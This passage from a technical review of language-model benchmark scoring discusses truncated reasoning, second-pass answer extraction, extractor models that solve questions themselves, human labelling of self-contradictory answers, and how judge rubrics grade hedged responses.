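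The token limit can't explain the main Tower of Hanoi result, though. Most models' accuracy collapsed before nine disks, when the list of moves needs only a few thousand tokens. Lawsen's corrected version acknowledges this and argues instead that models choose to stop early. It cites a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the response too long. Since models aren't normally told their limit, stopping early may be a general habit of abbreviating long lists rather than a response to the 64,000-token limit.

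Shojaee and colleagues responded with a revised paper that dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They also reported where the first wrong move occurred. It typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves with ten. This is strong evidence against truncation as the main cause of failure, because a model that knew the solution and ran out of space would leave a list of correct moves. But the typical position of the first mistake doesn't show how many responses ended early without one. Shojaee and colleagues had also filtered out responses that didn't follow the requested format, which may have removed some abbreviated lists.

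Lawsen tried another way around the limit by asking several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. The models wrote it with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm estimate. The test shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could carry out the steps themselves. In the original experiments, models failed at almost the same point even when the prompt gave them the method, which suggests that the difficulty was in carrying out the steps.

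Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the role of output length more directly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for only the next few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached, so no single response had to be long. The model still began to struggle at around eight disks. Removing the need for one long response wasn't enough to prevent this, but the test doesn't isolate the model's ability to plan, because mistakes can build up over many requests.

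The results for River Crossing were different. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only puzzles with a solution, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Shojaee and colleagues' models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards. The three-pair puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, so neither the token limit nor the impossible puzzles explain the failures there. The results may differ because the two studies tested different models. All of those models are now old enough that their scores are weak evidence of what current ones can do.

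Lawsen was right that the original grader gave the same zero for a wrong move, a list too long to fit and a puzzle with no solution. Shojaee and colleagues could separate some of these cases afterwards because a simulator had checked every move. Most benchmarks check only the final answer, so they don't record whether the reasoning was still correct when a response stopped early.

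## Asking the model for its answer a second time

A response can break off while the model is still checking a solution it has already reached. An evaluator can then give the unfinished response back to the model and ask for only the answer, called a *second-pass answer*. This usually takes less compute than letting the model reason for longer.

### How a second pass works

The procedure has four steps:

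1. The model reasons until it finishes or reaches the token limit.
2. Software combines the question with everything the model has written, and closes the reasoning trace if it is still open.
3. The software adds a short cue, such as "Answer:".
4. The model writes a few more tokens, or the software reads the probability of each option letter as the next token and takes the most probable one.

Reading the option probabilities is the older way of scoring multiple-choice benchmarks. In this version, the model reasons first, and the cue makes an option letter a likely next token.

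The truncated ducks response ends with "so the eggs left to sell". Given the cue "Answer:", a model might well write 18, although that number appears nowhere in the response. The main dispute about the method is whether 18 counts as the model's answer.

In the simplest variant, software closes the reasoning trace and the model continues the same response. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026), in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, tested a version that Qwen's developers document. If the model reaches its reasoning limit, software adds a sentence saying, in effect, that time is short and the model must answer from its thinking so far, then closes the trace. The model has up to 16 more tokens to give its answer, and a missing or malformed letter counts as wrong. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, do something similar when training small models to judge which of their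 answers to trust. If the reasoning ends without the marker "Answer:", their software appends it and reads the probability the model assigns to each option.

A precursor of this variant is *budget forcing*, which Muennighoff and colleagues introduced in early 2025. Nie and colleagues describe it as a way to control the length of reasoning chains. One way is to close the trace at a set limit, so that the model has to answer.

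A second variant makes a separate call to the same model, usually with reasoning switched off, with the question and the earlier response as input. The third variant makes that call to a different model. It is close to using a model as an extractor and has the same risk that the other model will solve the question itself.

All three variants need the text of the reasoning. If a provider withholds that text and the response stops before any visible output, the evaluator has nothing to give back to the model, so a second call asks the question again from scratch.

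### Gains over extraction rules

Jo and colleagues named their version *answer regeneration*. In a separate call with reasoning off, they gave the model its original prompt and response followed by "Answer:", and took the most probable option. They compared the result with the best extraction rule for each of their five models. This is a demanding baseline because an evaluator wouldn't normally know in advance which rule works best for each model.

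On MMLU, the second pass scored higher than the best rule for every model, by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, 3.1 for R1-Qwen3-8B, 4.0 for R1-Llama-8B and 5.0 for Qwen3-32B. On MMLU-Pro, it beat the harness's own rule by 0.3 to 8.1 points. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with free-text answers, it beat a phrase-matching rule by 2.8 to 20.2 points. The second pass scored lower only for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, where it scored 91.1% and a rule scored 91.9%.

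Some of the gain could be luck. Reading option probabilities always yields a letter, so a guess is right one time in four, whereas a response gets no credit if the extraction rule finds no answer in it.

Hand labels are better evidence. Jo and colleagues sampled 300 MMLU responses on which the rule and the second pass disagreed, and labelled the answer that the reasoning in each one reached. The second pass matched these labels far more often than the rule did. But the comparison leaves out responses that gave no definite answer or gave several, which is where a second pass is most likely to produce an answer that the response didn't settle on.

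Both methods looked worse in a similar check on GSM8K. When they disagreed, the second pass was correct in 16.3% of cases, the rule was correct in 6.1%, and both were wrong in the remaining 77.6%.

A second pass can extract the answer more reliably than a pattern when a question asks for the *incorrect* option. While working through the options, a model may write that statement B is correct, and a pattern that looks for "is correct" then extracts B. On a second pass, a model that is given the question can recognize that this rules B out.

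### Unfinished reasoning

Jo and colleagues also report that the second pass raised accuracy on responses whose reasoning never finished. These responses made up 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's MMLU output, and the best rule already got 37.1% of them right, so correcting the rest would add less than 1.8 points. At least 3.2 points of the model's 5.0-point overall gain must have come from responses that had finished.

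Nie and colleagues designed a second pass for truncated responses. They give reasoning and answering separate token limits, which they call *split-budget generation*. Qwen3-8B first tried each of the 500 problems in MATH-500 with reasoning off and a limit of 512 tokens. It finished 216 of them, and the software accepted those answers. The model then reasoned about the other 284 for up to 4,096 tokens each and finished 127. For the remaining 157, it received its unfinished reasoning in a separate call, with reasoning off and up to 256 tokens to answer. It got 51.6% of these right.

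The whole system scored 74.0%, and ordinary reasoning with a single 4,096-token limit scored 71.0%. The difference is 15 problems, and the 95% confidence interval for the higher score runs from 70.0% to 77.7%. The system also begins with a direct attempt. A version with that attempt but no separate answering step scored 71.8%, so the second pass accounts for 2.2 points of the 3-point gain.

The separate answering step helped more when more reasoning attempts were cut off. With a reasoning limit of 2,048 tokens, 91% of attempts hit the limit, and the step raised the score from 55.0% to 67.2%. The model still scored slightly higher, 68.4%, at that limit with reasoning switched off. The design of the answering step also mattered. At 4,096 tokens, a version with a 512-token answer limit and a retry after doubtful extractions scored 78.8%, compared with 72.4% for a matched system without the separate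 step.

Northen and Wang (2026), in *Beyond the greenwash*, tested whether models choose environmentally destructive options under pressure. The models initially had to choose an option within 16 tokens, and about 95% of the responses from two reasoning models could not be parsed. Northen and Wang then let the models finish reasoning and made a structured request, which constrains the output to a fixed format. If that failed, they asked once more. Every affected model then gave a usable answer on 96–100% of items.

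Those percentages are the share of items with a usable answer, not accuracy. The repair made two changes at once, giving the models room to reason and asking them a second time. No follow-up could have recovered a decision from a response that contained only 16 tokens of preamble.

The same approach worked much worse on three newer open models in September 2026. With a budget of 800 tokens, GLM-4.7-Flash gave a usable answer on 45% of items, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 35% and Qwen3.6-27B on 25%. Northen and Wang withheld these models' scores, which seems right with so many answers missing. They conclude that the models failed to commit to an option, because no request produced a technical error. But running out of tokens doesn't normally produce a technical error either, and 800 tokens isn't much for a model that reasons at length.

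### When an answer becomes available

Researchers also use second passes to study the reasoning itself, by asking for an answer at several points in a trace.

Carlon and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B on 500 MMLU-Pro questions. Responses that finished before the cut-off kept their own answers.

| Reasoning allowed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.4% |
| 512 tokens | 60.0% |
| 2,048 tokens | 70.8% |
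| 8,192 tokens | 76.6% |
| Full trace | 76.8% |

In the tests by Ballon and colleagues, accuracy rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace. An evaluator who stops a model halfway and asks for its answer may therefore miss much of the benefit of reasoning.

Neither set of results shows when the model settles on an answer. A forced choice produces an answer at any point, and Qwen3-14B got half of these questions right before it had done any reasoning. Carlon and colleagues likewise say that their measurements show which answer is available at a given point, not when the model settled on it.

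The forced answers depend on what the trace contains. Ballon and colleagues replaced traces with other text of the same length and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy of answering directly.

| Text given to the model | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| Its own full trace | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| The same tokens in random order | +0.3 to +10.8 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
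| A trace for a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |

Giving the model reasoning about the wrong question could make it do much worse than giving it no reasoning. These replacements would make little difference if the model ignored the text and answered from the question alone.

Option probabilities have formatting problems too. Qwen3-8B used a box command in 27% of its traces, which biased the forced choice towards option A. Its accuracy was substantially lower with the full trace than with the first nine-tenths of it. Someone who looked only at the final score might have concluded that the last tenth of the reasoning made the model's answers worse. To guard against this kind of error, Carlon and colleagues also report the total probability the model gives to valid option letters. If that total is low, the model was probably about to write something other than a letter.

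### Reading an old answer or producing a new one

The main objection to a second pass is that the language model may produce a new answer instead of extracting the one in the first response. The score would then credit the first response with work done in the second pass. An extraction rule avoids this problem because it can't do any more mathematics, though it can pick the wrong part of a response.

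When a response is finished and in a simple format, asking the model again usually produces the same answer. Carlon and colleagues removed the final answers from such responses, gave the reasoning back to the model and forced it to choose an option. The forced answer matched the original in 98.3–100% of cases, depending on the model, benchmark and settings. Agreement could be lower for responses that contradict themselves, because their reasoning supports a different option from the declared answer. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that a regenerated answer can differ from one the model had explicitly given.

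A truncated response may not contain an answer. In one test on GSM8K, Nie and colleagues let Qwen3-8B reason for 256 tokens, then gave the trace to the same model with reasoning off and allowed another 256 tokens for the answer. Accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 18.0% for pattern matching on the truncated responses. The second pass therefore either found many answers that the pattern missed or completed calculations that the trace had left unfinished, as in the ducks example.

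However, the model seems to have relied on the unfinished trace instead of solving the problems from scratch. In the two-pass test, the answering step added only about eight tokens to the reasoning, too few for a new written solution. With reasoning off and no trace to read, the model wrote 147 tokens on average and scored 87.0%, higher than in the two-pass test.

Jo and colleagues test this more directly by changing which model gives the final answer. Each column in the table below covers one model's MMLU responses, and each row shows the score when a different method or model supplies the answer. The small models are Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B.

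| Source of the final answer | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best extraction rule | 82.1% | 83.8% | 82.1% | 77.6% | 64.8% |
| Same model | 87.1% | 85.0% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 68.8% |
| Three small models | 86.3–86.9% | 84.4–84.9% | 81.8–82.5% | 79.6–80.3% | 67.5–68.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.4% | 85.2% | 83.3% | 82.0% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.1% | 85.2% | 83.7% | 82.6% | 72.1% |
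| Same model, without any reasoning | 78.4% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 66.2% | 53.0% |

The small models' results support the view that a second pass mostly extracts answers already in the text. The small models are unlikely to solve many questions that a model with 8 or 32 billion parameters couldn't, yet they score within about 1.5 points of the original model in every column. For Qwen3-32B, they reproduce at least 4.2 of the 5.0 points gained over the best rule, so most of that gain must come from answers that were written in a form the rule couldn't match. For Qwen3-8B, the gain over the rule was small, and the small models hardly reproduce it.

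The last column supports the opposite conclusion. When Qwen3-8B supplies the final answer, R1-Llama-8B's score rises from 68.8% to 72.5%, which suggests that a stronger second model adds its own knowledge. Qwen3-8B scores 72.2% on MMLU without any reasoning, so it could have reached about the same score without reading R1-Llama-8B's responses.

But Qwen3-32B scores 78.4% without reasoning and only 72.1% when it answers from R1-Llama's responses. If it had ignored them, it would have scored near 78%. It seems to have followed R1-Llama's reasoning in most cases, including many where that reasoning was wrong, and to have corrected it in some. Part of the rise may also come from the Qwen models being better at finding the answer in a messy response. Hand-labeling the responses whose answers changed could show which changes were corrections and which came from better answer extraction.

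A second model can also lower a score. When R1-Qwen3-8B supplied the final answers for Qwen3-14B's responses, the score fell from 85.0% to 81.0%, below the score from the best extraction rule. The much smaller Qwen3-0.6B gave 84.4% on the same responses, so a model's size is a poor guide to how well it will supply final answers.

Ballon and colleagues measured how strongly a wrong trace influences another model. They took partial traces that had led one model to a wrong answer on GPQA Diamond and gave them to a second, usually stronger model.

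| Second model's response | After 20% of the trace | After 80% of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once, correctly | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% |
| Answers at once, with the same wrong answer | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% |
| Reasons further, then answers correctly | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% |

The more of the trace the second model saw, the more often it repeated the mistake. Letting it reason further made it much more likely to correct the mistake. These corrections help someone who wants the right answer, but a benchmark score for the first model should include as few of them as possible. An evaluator who wants the second model only to extract the first model's answer should therefore turn reasoning off and allow only a short reply.

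### Does a more plausible ranking support the method?

Qwen3-14B ranked above Qwen3-32B on MMLU under the best extraction rules, but the second pass put the three Qwen3 models in order of size. Jo and colleagues argue that the second ranking fits the usual pattern of larger models in a family doing better, and that the extraction rules probably caused the first.

It is reasonable to expect larger models to score higher when the models come from one family and had similar training, and a surprising order is a good reason to check the scoring. But the expected order is only weak evidence that a particular scoring method is right. People run benchmarks partly to find out whether a larger model is better, and they can't learn that from a benchmark if they chose its scoring method because it ranks larger models higher.

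The ranking also doesn't show whether the second pass took its answer from the first response or solved the question again. Without any reasoning, the three models score 78.4%, 75.7% and 72.2%, which puts them in the same order, so a second pass that ignored the first response would also have produced this ranking.

The argument is stronger when a small model supplies all the final answers. Whichever of the three small models is used, the Qwen3 models still rank 32B, 14B, 8B. Since the same small model answers for all three Qwen3 models, the order must come from differences in the Qwen3 responses. This makes it more likely that the rules had underrated Qwen3-32B. The hand-labelled disagreements support the same conclusion without assuming anything about model size.

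### What the score measures and what it costs

A second-pass score measures the model together with an added answering step, so it can be very different from how often the model delivers an answer unaided. Carlon and colleagues ran Qwen3-14B repeatedly on their MMLU-Pro questions with a limit of 512 tokens. It finished with a correct answer in 18.2% of runs. Counting forced answers from the unfinished runs raised its accuracy to 59.7%. Software that discards unfinished responses would get the first result, and a product with the extra step built in would get something closer to the second. Carlon and colleagues recommend reporting the two scores separately.

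The second pass also hides faults in the first response, because it returns a single answer even if the model ran out of tokens, contradicted itself or offered two candidates. Readers can't tell how often that happened from the second-pass score alone, so the results should still include the first pass's truncation rate.

Which model should give the final answer depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Jo and colleagues recommend the model under test, because giving a final answer is part of the task. This is fair if the score describes a complete system. If the second pass is only meant to replace an extraction rule, using the same small model for every system seems better, since it contributes less knowledge and treats all systems alike. The evaluator needs to check that model against hand labels first, given how much R1-Qwen3-8B lowered other models' scores.

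The extra step uses tokens that a stated limit may not include. In the split-budget test on MATH-500, a problem that went through every stage could use 4,864 tokens, although the result is labeled 4,096. The average was lower than for ordinary reasoning (2,401 tokens against 2,567) because the model answered many problems directly. But the model must also reprocess the old trace. For the version that scored 78.8%, Nie and colleagues put this at an average of 1,286 tokens per problem, on top of 2,645 generated tokens.

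Short continuations are easy to miss when comparing models. Qwen3.5-27B's GSM8K runs with a 512-token limit averaged 528 tokens because software gave 99.3% of its responses a few extra tokens to answer in. The 8B model's main runs at the same limit had no continuation and relied on text patterns to find the answer. Qwen3.5-27B scored lower even with the continuation, so the continuation probably doesn't explain the gap, but it could determine which model ranks higher when scores are closer.

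As with a cascade of patterns, the step that yields an answer can differ between models. In Northen and Wang's September tests, Gemma-3-27B gave all 240 of its answers in response to the structured request, while GLM-4.5-Air gave none that way and 236 in response to the follow-up. Northen and Wang publish these counts with the scores, so readers can see which results depended on asking again.

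## Human labelling of contradictory answers

Researchers can check which extraction rules are right by having people read the responses and label each one with its intended answer, or as having none. They then compare each rule's output with those labels. Labelling is also a good way to find contradictory responses, because most rules extract a single answer from them without flagging the contradiction.

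### A thousand labelled responses

Molfese and colleagues tested eight open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on MMLU-Redux, a set of 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had reviewed for errors. They limited each response to 512 tokens and used four prompts. One gave only the question and options, one asked for reasoning followed by an answer line, one asked for the answer line alone, and one included five example questions with answers.

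They then sampled 1,000 responses, 250 from each prompt. Four PhD students labelled 400 each, including 200 that all four read so that the researchers could measure their agreement. The students didn't know the reference answer or which model had written each response. This was sensible, since someone who knows that A is right may be more inclined to find A in an ambiguous text.

The students could accept an answer that a model only implied, as long as its reasoning was coherent. Otherwise they chose "no valid answer" and gave a reason, which they did 58 times.

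| Reason for "no valid answer" | Reasoning prompt (250 responses) | Other prompts (750 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting answers | 11 | 12 |
| Reached the token limit | 10 | 5 |
| Irrelevant, such as choosing an option that doesn't exist | 7 | 5 |
| Refused to answer | 1 | 5 |
| Paired a letter with another option's text | 0 | 2 |

Conflicting answers were the most common reason, occurring in 2.3% of all responses and 4.4% of responses to the reasoning prompt. The 4.4% figure is based on only 11 cases, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 2.5% to 7.7%.

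One question asked on which continent most Venus figurines (small prehistoric statues) were found. The model wrote that most came from Europe, then finished with "Answer: B. Africa". Another model explained that interfering light waves can both reinforce and cancel each other, but chose the option that mentioned only reinforcement instead of "Both of these". A third went through four statements about a cubic function and called each one correct.

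### How closely the rules match people

Molfese and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement two labellers would reach by chance. On their scale, 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. They tested letter probabilities, a sequence of 18 text patterns, and two versions of xFinder, a language model that other researchers had trained to extract answers.

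| Method | Question only | Reasoning, then answer line | Answer line only | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Letter probabilities | 74.7 | Not used | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 94.8 | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Between people | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

Every method did well when the model wrote only an answer line. With the reasoning prompt, agreement with the human label fell to 84.3 for the patterns and 89.7 for the larger extractor, while agreement between people was still 97.0. If the four letters are about equally common, the patterns differed from the human label on roughly 12% of responses, the larger extractor on 8%, and one person from another on 2%. The smaller extractor scored 0.6 higher than the larger one, a difference of about one response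 in 250.

The patterns' errors could make it look as if reasoning before answering made a model worse. When scored with the patterns, Llama-2-7B seemed to drop from 43.1% to 37.7% when asked to reason first. When scored with xFinder, it barely changed, from 43.3% to 43.7%. Llama-3.2-1B also showed a false drop of 5.4 points with the patterns.

### Contradictions that extractors miss

Molfese and colleagues read the responses on which xFinder and the students disagreed. Most often, xFinder had returned a letter where the students had recorded no valid answer. In the cubic example, it returned A, the correct option, so a benchmark using xFinder would have given the model credit for a response that endorsed all four options.

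To test this weakness on a larger scale, the researchers built a set of 2,000 invalid responses. For the first thousand, Gemini 1.5 Flash took real responses and replaced the answer with a different option but left the reasoning unchanged. For the second thousand, it wrote explanations that argued for several options at once. They checked the results by hand and kept only those that had come out as intended.

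| Extractor | Recognised inconsistent reasoning | Recognised multiple answers |
|---|---|---|
| xFinder, 8 billion parameters | 1.9% | 10.9% |
| xFinder, 500 million parameters | 0.6% | 0.9% |

These are very low rates for models whose training included the label "no valid answer". However, the set contains no valid responses, so an extractor that always returned "no valid answer" would score 100%, and the set can't be used to measure how often an extractor would reject a valid one.

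The 1.9% figure also depends on how the evaluator wants to treat contradictions. When the reasoning supports B but the stated answer is A, an extractor that returns A is correct unless the evaluator wants it to flag the conflict. Returning a single letter is harder to justify for the multiple-answer responses, because they have no single final answer.

### Extractors that answer the question themselves

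An extractor usually receives the question and options as well as the response, so it can solve the problem when the response doesn't. Molfese and colleagues tested this with responses that made no choice. One kind listed the options and added that one of them was right and easy to identify. Another introduced "the correct option" and then listed every option. The table gives results on MMLU-Redux. Its last column is the product of the two before it, which is the share of these responses that would earn credit.

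| Extractor and response | Returned a letter | Letter was right | Earned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion, "one of these is right" | 58.9% | 68.2% | 40.2% |
| 8 billion, all options listed as correct | 15.3% | 74.8% | 11.4% |
| 500 million, "one of these is right" | 45.7% | 29.3% | 13.4% |
| 500 million, all options listed as correct | 96.9% | 23.1% | 22.4% |

Guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time, so the larger extractor must have been answering many of the questions itself. The smaller one also returned letters that had no basis in the response, but it did little better than guessing because it mostly could not answer the questions itself. On ARC-Challenge, an easier set of school science questions, the larger extractor would have given credit to 56% of the first kind of empty response.

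This credit is the recovery rate *r* in the earlier arithmetic of unanswered items. If 5.8% of a model's responses were invalid, as in the labelled sample, an *r* of 40.2% would add 2.3 points to its score. If 20% were invalid, it would add 8 points. A weak model would gain as much per invalid response as a strong one, because the knowledge comes from the extractor. The 40.2% comes from responses that Molfese and colleagues wrote to provoke this behaviour, so the rate for ordinary invalid responses could be much lower.

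Stronger models may be more prone to this, since they can solve more of the questions. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a similar case in which GPT-5.4 had to evaluate a student's reasoning. The student's answer was right, but the steps were out of order. GPT-5.4 worked out each value from scratch, confirmed the answer and ignored the order of the steps.

One precaution is to withhold the question from the extractor. This makes it harder for the extractor to solve the problem itself, although many responses restate the question. It also removes information the extractor sometimes needs, as when a response gives an option's text without its letter.

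### How often models contradict themselves

The rate depends heavily on the model and the task. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (Rao, Rachuri and Vemuri, 2026) tested models on logic problems with invented operators. A typical prompt defines an operator called BLIF with a table of its four possible results, says which letters are true, and asks for the value of (A BLIF B) BLIF C. That problem takes two steps, which the researchers call depth 2. A program can check every step, so nobody has to judge whether the reasoning is right.

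At depth 7, Claude Sonnet 4 got 31 of 450 problems wrong. In all 31, its written steps correctly reached "True", but it then answered "False". GPT-4o made no errors at that depth, and Claude made only five at depth 8, so the problem was largely confined to one model and one length. The same kind of error accounted for 17 of Claude's 19 errors on problems that mixed operators, so it was not limited to problems that repeat one operator.

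Rao and colleagues also showed each of the 31 chains to Claude and GPT-4o in new conversations and asked what value the last step had computed. Claude answered correctly for all 31 and GPT-4o for 30. The right answer was therefore easy to read from the text, and the error arose when Claude stated its conclusion. On a separate set of 300 depth-7 problems, Claude made 34 errors of this type, and none when the prompt made it look up each step in the table.

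They describe the failure as structural because its rate hardly changed with the randomness of Claude's sampling, from 57 of 900 responses at the lowest setting to 51 of 900 at the highest. But the error didn't reliably recur on the same problems. When they reran the original 31 problems at the lowest setting, only 46% of the responses contradicted themselves again.

Boolean puzzles are unusual because every step can be checked exactly. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each response to a factual question and asked people which option the remaining reasoning supported, or whether it was inconclusive. In a sample of 72 annotations, two readers chose the same answer 80% of the time, with a kappa of 0.7 (1 is perfect agreement). Llama-4-Scout then did the same task for about 66,600 responses from six models in six languages, mostly to questions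 about history and politics.

The inferred answer differed from the declared one in 0.9% to 3.1% of English responses, depending on the model, and in 8.5% to 13.3% of Korean ones. Qwen3-32B's English rate fell from 2.2% to 0.9% when its reasoning mode was turned on. Mismatches were more common when the declared answer was wrong, occurring in 3.4% to 12.9% of those English responses.

These rates are rough. In the 24 cases where both human readers agreed on an answer, Llama-4-Scout matched it only 15 times. Ovalle and colleagues kept only the responses for which Llama-4-Scout chose a letter, so their rates leave out inconclusive reasoning. They also used software to translate the other languages into English first, and a translation error could look like a contradiction. The gap between English and Korean may therefore overstate how much more often the models contradict themselves in Korean.

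*Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* reports much higher figures for a similar-sounding category, "self-contradiction loops". Its researchers labelled about 5,000 responses by hand and identified the main pattern in each long one. These loops were the main pattern in 34% of the long responses from o3 and o4-mini and 31% of those from GPT-5, compared with 3% to 5% for standard models. But a loop need not produce a contradictory answer. In the paper's example, o3-mini finds that 89 is the largest of five numbers, doubts this repeatedly and then answers 89.

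The study's parser audit, which attributed nearly half of the failures to contradictory answers, used a small sample, and its overall failure rate doesn't match its own breakdown. It reports 1.3%, but weighting each parser stage's failure rate by the share of responses that stage handled gives 8.4%. The study excludes these failures from accuracy partly on the grounds that they are genuine model problems, but that seems a better reason to count them as wrong.

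### Right answers that a model abandons

A model can also reach the right answer during its reasoning and then give a wrong final answer. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) forced an answer after every step of each reasoning trace and counted the problems on which a forced answer was right but the final answer was wrong.

| Model | GPQA | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
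| Qwen3 | 22.1% | 33.3% |
| InternS1 | 20.3% | 33.3% |

Most of these cases probably aren't contradictory responses. If a model's reasoning first points to B, then marks an earlier step as wrong and concludes D, the finished reasoning supports D. Some of the early right answers must also be luck. Qwen3's GPQA traces averaged about 125 steps, and each step gave the model another chance to pick the right option out of four. Luck is a weaker explanation on AIME, where the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. In tests with images, Caldarella and colleagues also found that models abandoned right answers more often on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, whereas guessing would make this more common on multiple-choice questions.

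A judge model attributed most failures in the image tests to faulty logic or a misreading of the image, and few to arithmetic. One case ended in a contradiction. Asked about a food web, a model first answered correctly that krill would decrease if the gulls disappeared, but its final answer was herring, even though its explanation was that herring would increase.

A grader that gave credit for a right answer anywhere in the trace would raise Qwen3's GPQA score from 55.8% to 77.9%. That score would be misleading, because only someone with the reference answer would know where to stop reading. Caldarella and colleagues also tried a rule that didn't use the reference answer and stopped once the forced answer had stayed the same for five steps. On the image benchmarks, this rule lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%.

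### Labels for newer models

The eight models that Molfese and colleagues tested are old and small. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and none is a reasoning model with a separate trace. Current models may contradict themselves less often because they are more capable, or they may do so in different ways because they write much more. Studies from 2026 include newer models but don't repeat the labelling.

*RFEval* (2026) had people identify which answer a reasoning model's text supported. Agreement (kappa) was 0.921, both between people and between people and a language model doing the same task. This suggests that a good model can take over much of this labelling. Agreement on whether the reasoning contained a flaw was lower, at about 0.70 for both comparisons.

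The readers for *RFEval* saw the reference answer and the model's declared answer, unlike those who judged Ovalle and colleagues' shortened traces. That may be one reason the *RFEval* readers agreed more often, since a visible answer can influence how someone reads an unclear argument. To find contradictions, it seems safer to hide the declared answer until the reader has decided what the reasoning supports.

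*Seeing Is Not Checking* (2026) uses software instead. It gives models a false statement about an image, then compares the answer in the thinking text with the final answer, using the same rule to extract both. In a check on the final answers, the rule matched the official classification for 90.7% of traces. An error rate of about 9% would be larger than most English mismatch rates in *Beg to Differ*, so a study that relies on such a rule alone could mistake extraction errors for contradictions.

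### Three ways to score a contradiction

An evaluator can grade the declared answer, grade the answer that the reasoning supports, or mark the response invalid. The Venus figurines response has correct reasoning and a wrong declaration. This invented response to the ducks problem has the opposite fault:

> 16 − 3 = 13 eggs, and 13 × 2 = 26 dollars.  
> ANSWER: 18

| Policy | Venus figurines | Ducks |
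|---|---|---|
| Grade the declared answer | Wrong | Correct |
| Grade what the reasoning supports | Correct | Wrong |
| Mark invalid and count as wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mark invalid and exclude | Not counted | Not counted |

The best argument for grading the declared answer is that people and software act on it. Someone who asked about the figurines and read only the last line would get the wrong continent. Software can also apply this policy uniformly to every model, including those whose providers hide the trace.

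Grading only the final answer gives the model credit for the ducks response, although its working doesn't produce 18. This seems to be a weakness, since the model may have memorised or guessed the number. But failing the response could penalise the model for a poor account of a sound calculation, because written reasoning is often an incomplete record of how a model got its answer. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) examined 697 traces with wrong answers and found 434 in which the answer couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some of those traces were contradictory, while others were truncated or contained no calculation. The paper also notes that some providers show only a summary of the real trace.

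Grading what the reasoning supports makes more sense when the benchmark is meant to test reasoning. Claude scored 93.1% at depth 7 in the logic tests. Giving credit for the 31 correct chains would raise that to 100%, which better describes how well it carried out the steps. In the Venus response, too, the model plainly stated the relevant fact.

Someone has to decide what the reasoning supports, and an extractor could supply "Europe" from background knowledge of Venus figurines rather than from the response. An evaluator who gives credit for the Venus response also has to take it away from the ducks response, because otherwise the policy could only raise scores. By Ovalle and colleagues' figures, about 1.8% of Qwen2.5-72B's English responses declared a correct answer that the reasoning didn't support, and about 1.3% declared a wrong answer that it didn't support. Grading the reasoning would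 therefore lower the model's score by between 0.5 and 1.8 points, depending on how many of the wrong declarations followed reasoning that supported the right option.

Molfese and colleagues' students marked contradictory responses invalid, which avoids choosing between two answers when the text gives no good reason to prefer either. This policy works best for cases like the cubic function, where the model's output gave all four options as correct and any single letter would be arbitrary. It is harder to justify when a response has one clear answer line, because that line identifies the model's answer.

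This policy also requires the evaluator to find the contradictions, which xFinder almost never did. The score then depends on whether invalid responses stay in the denominator. If the 31 invalid logic responses count as wrong, Claude scores 93.1%, the same as for its declared answers. If the evaluator excludes them, Claude scores 100%, the same as for its reasoning.

Grading the declared answer seems the best default for a general leaderboard, with "invalid" reserved for responses that declare several answers. The published rates suggest that this choice would usually change an English score by no more than a few points. A benchmark that tests reasoning can grade it separately from the final answer, as *Does Accuracy Equal Evidence?* (2026) does. The reasoning grade needs a strict definition. In one response the paper discusses, Claude accepted the reasoning behind a correct numerical answer,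 but a human auditor rejected it because the text put 18.13 in a range that started at 18.5.

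## Hedged answers, several answers at once, and the judges that grade them

A judge model receives the question, the reference answer, the response and written grading instructions called a *rubric*, and returns a verdict. The verdict is usually straightforward when the response gives one answer, but it can depend on the rubric's wording when the response gives two answers, or gives one and then casts doubt on it.

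### What rubrics tell the judge

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, trained five models to write more warmly and tested whether they made more mistakes. Their judge, GPT-4o, had to mark a response correct if "ANY part" of it matched the reference answer, and could mark it incorrect only if it matched a known wrong answer or contradicted the right one. These rules keep the judge from failing a right answer because of the chatty text around it. But a response that gives both the right answer and a known wrong one meets both conditions. Read literally, the rubric makes that response correct, although a judge could easily mark it incorrect.

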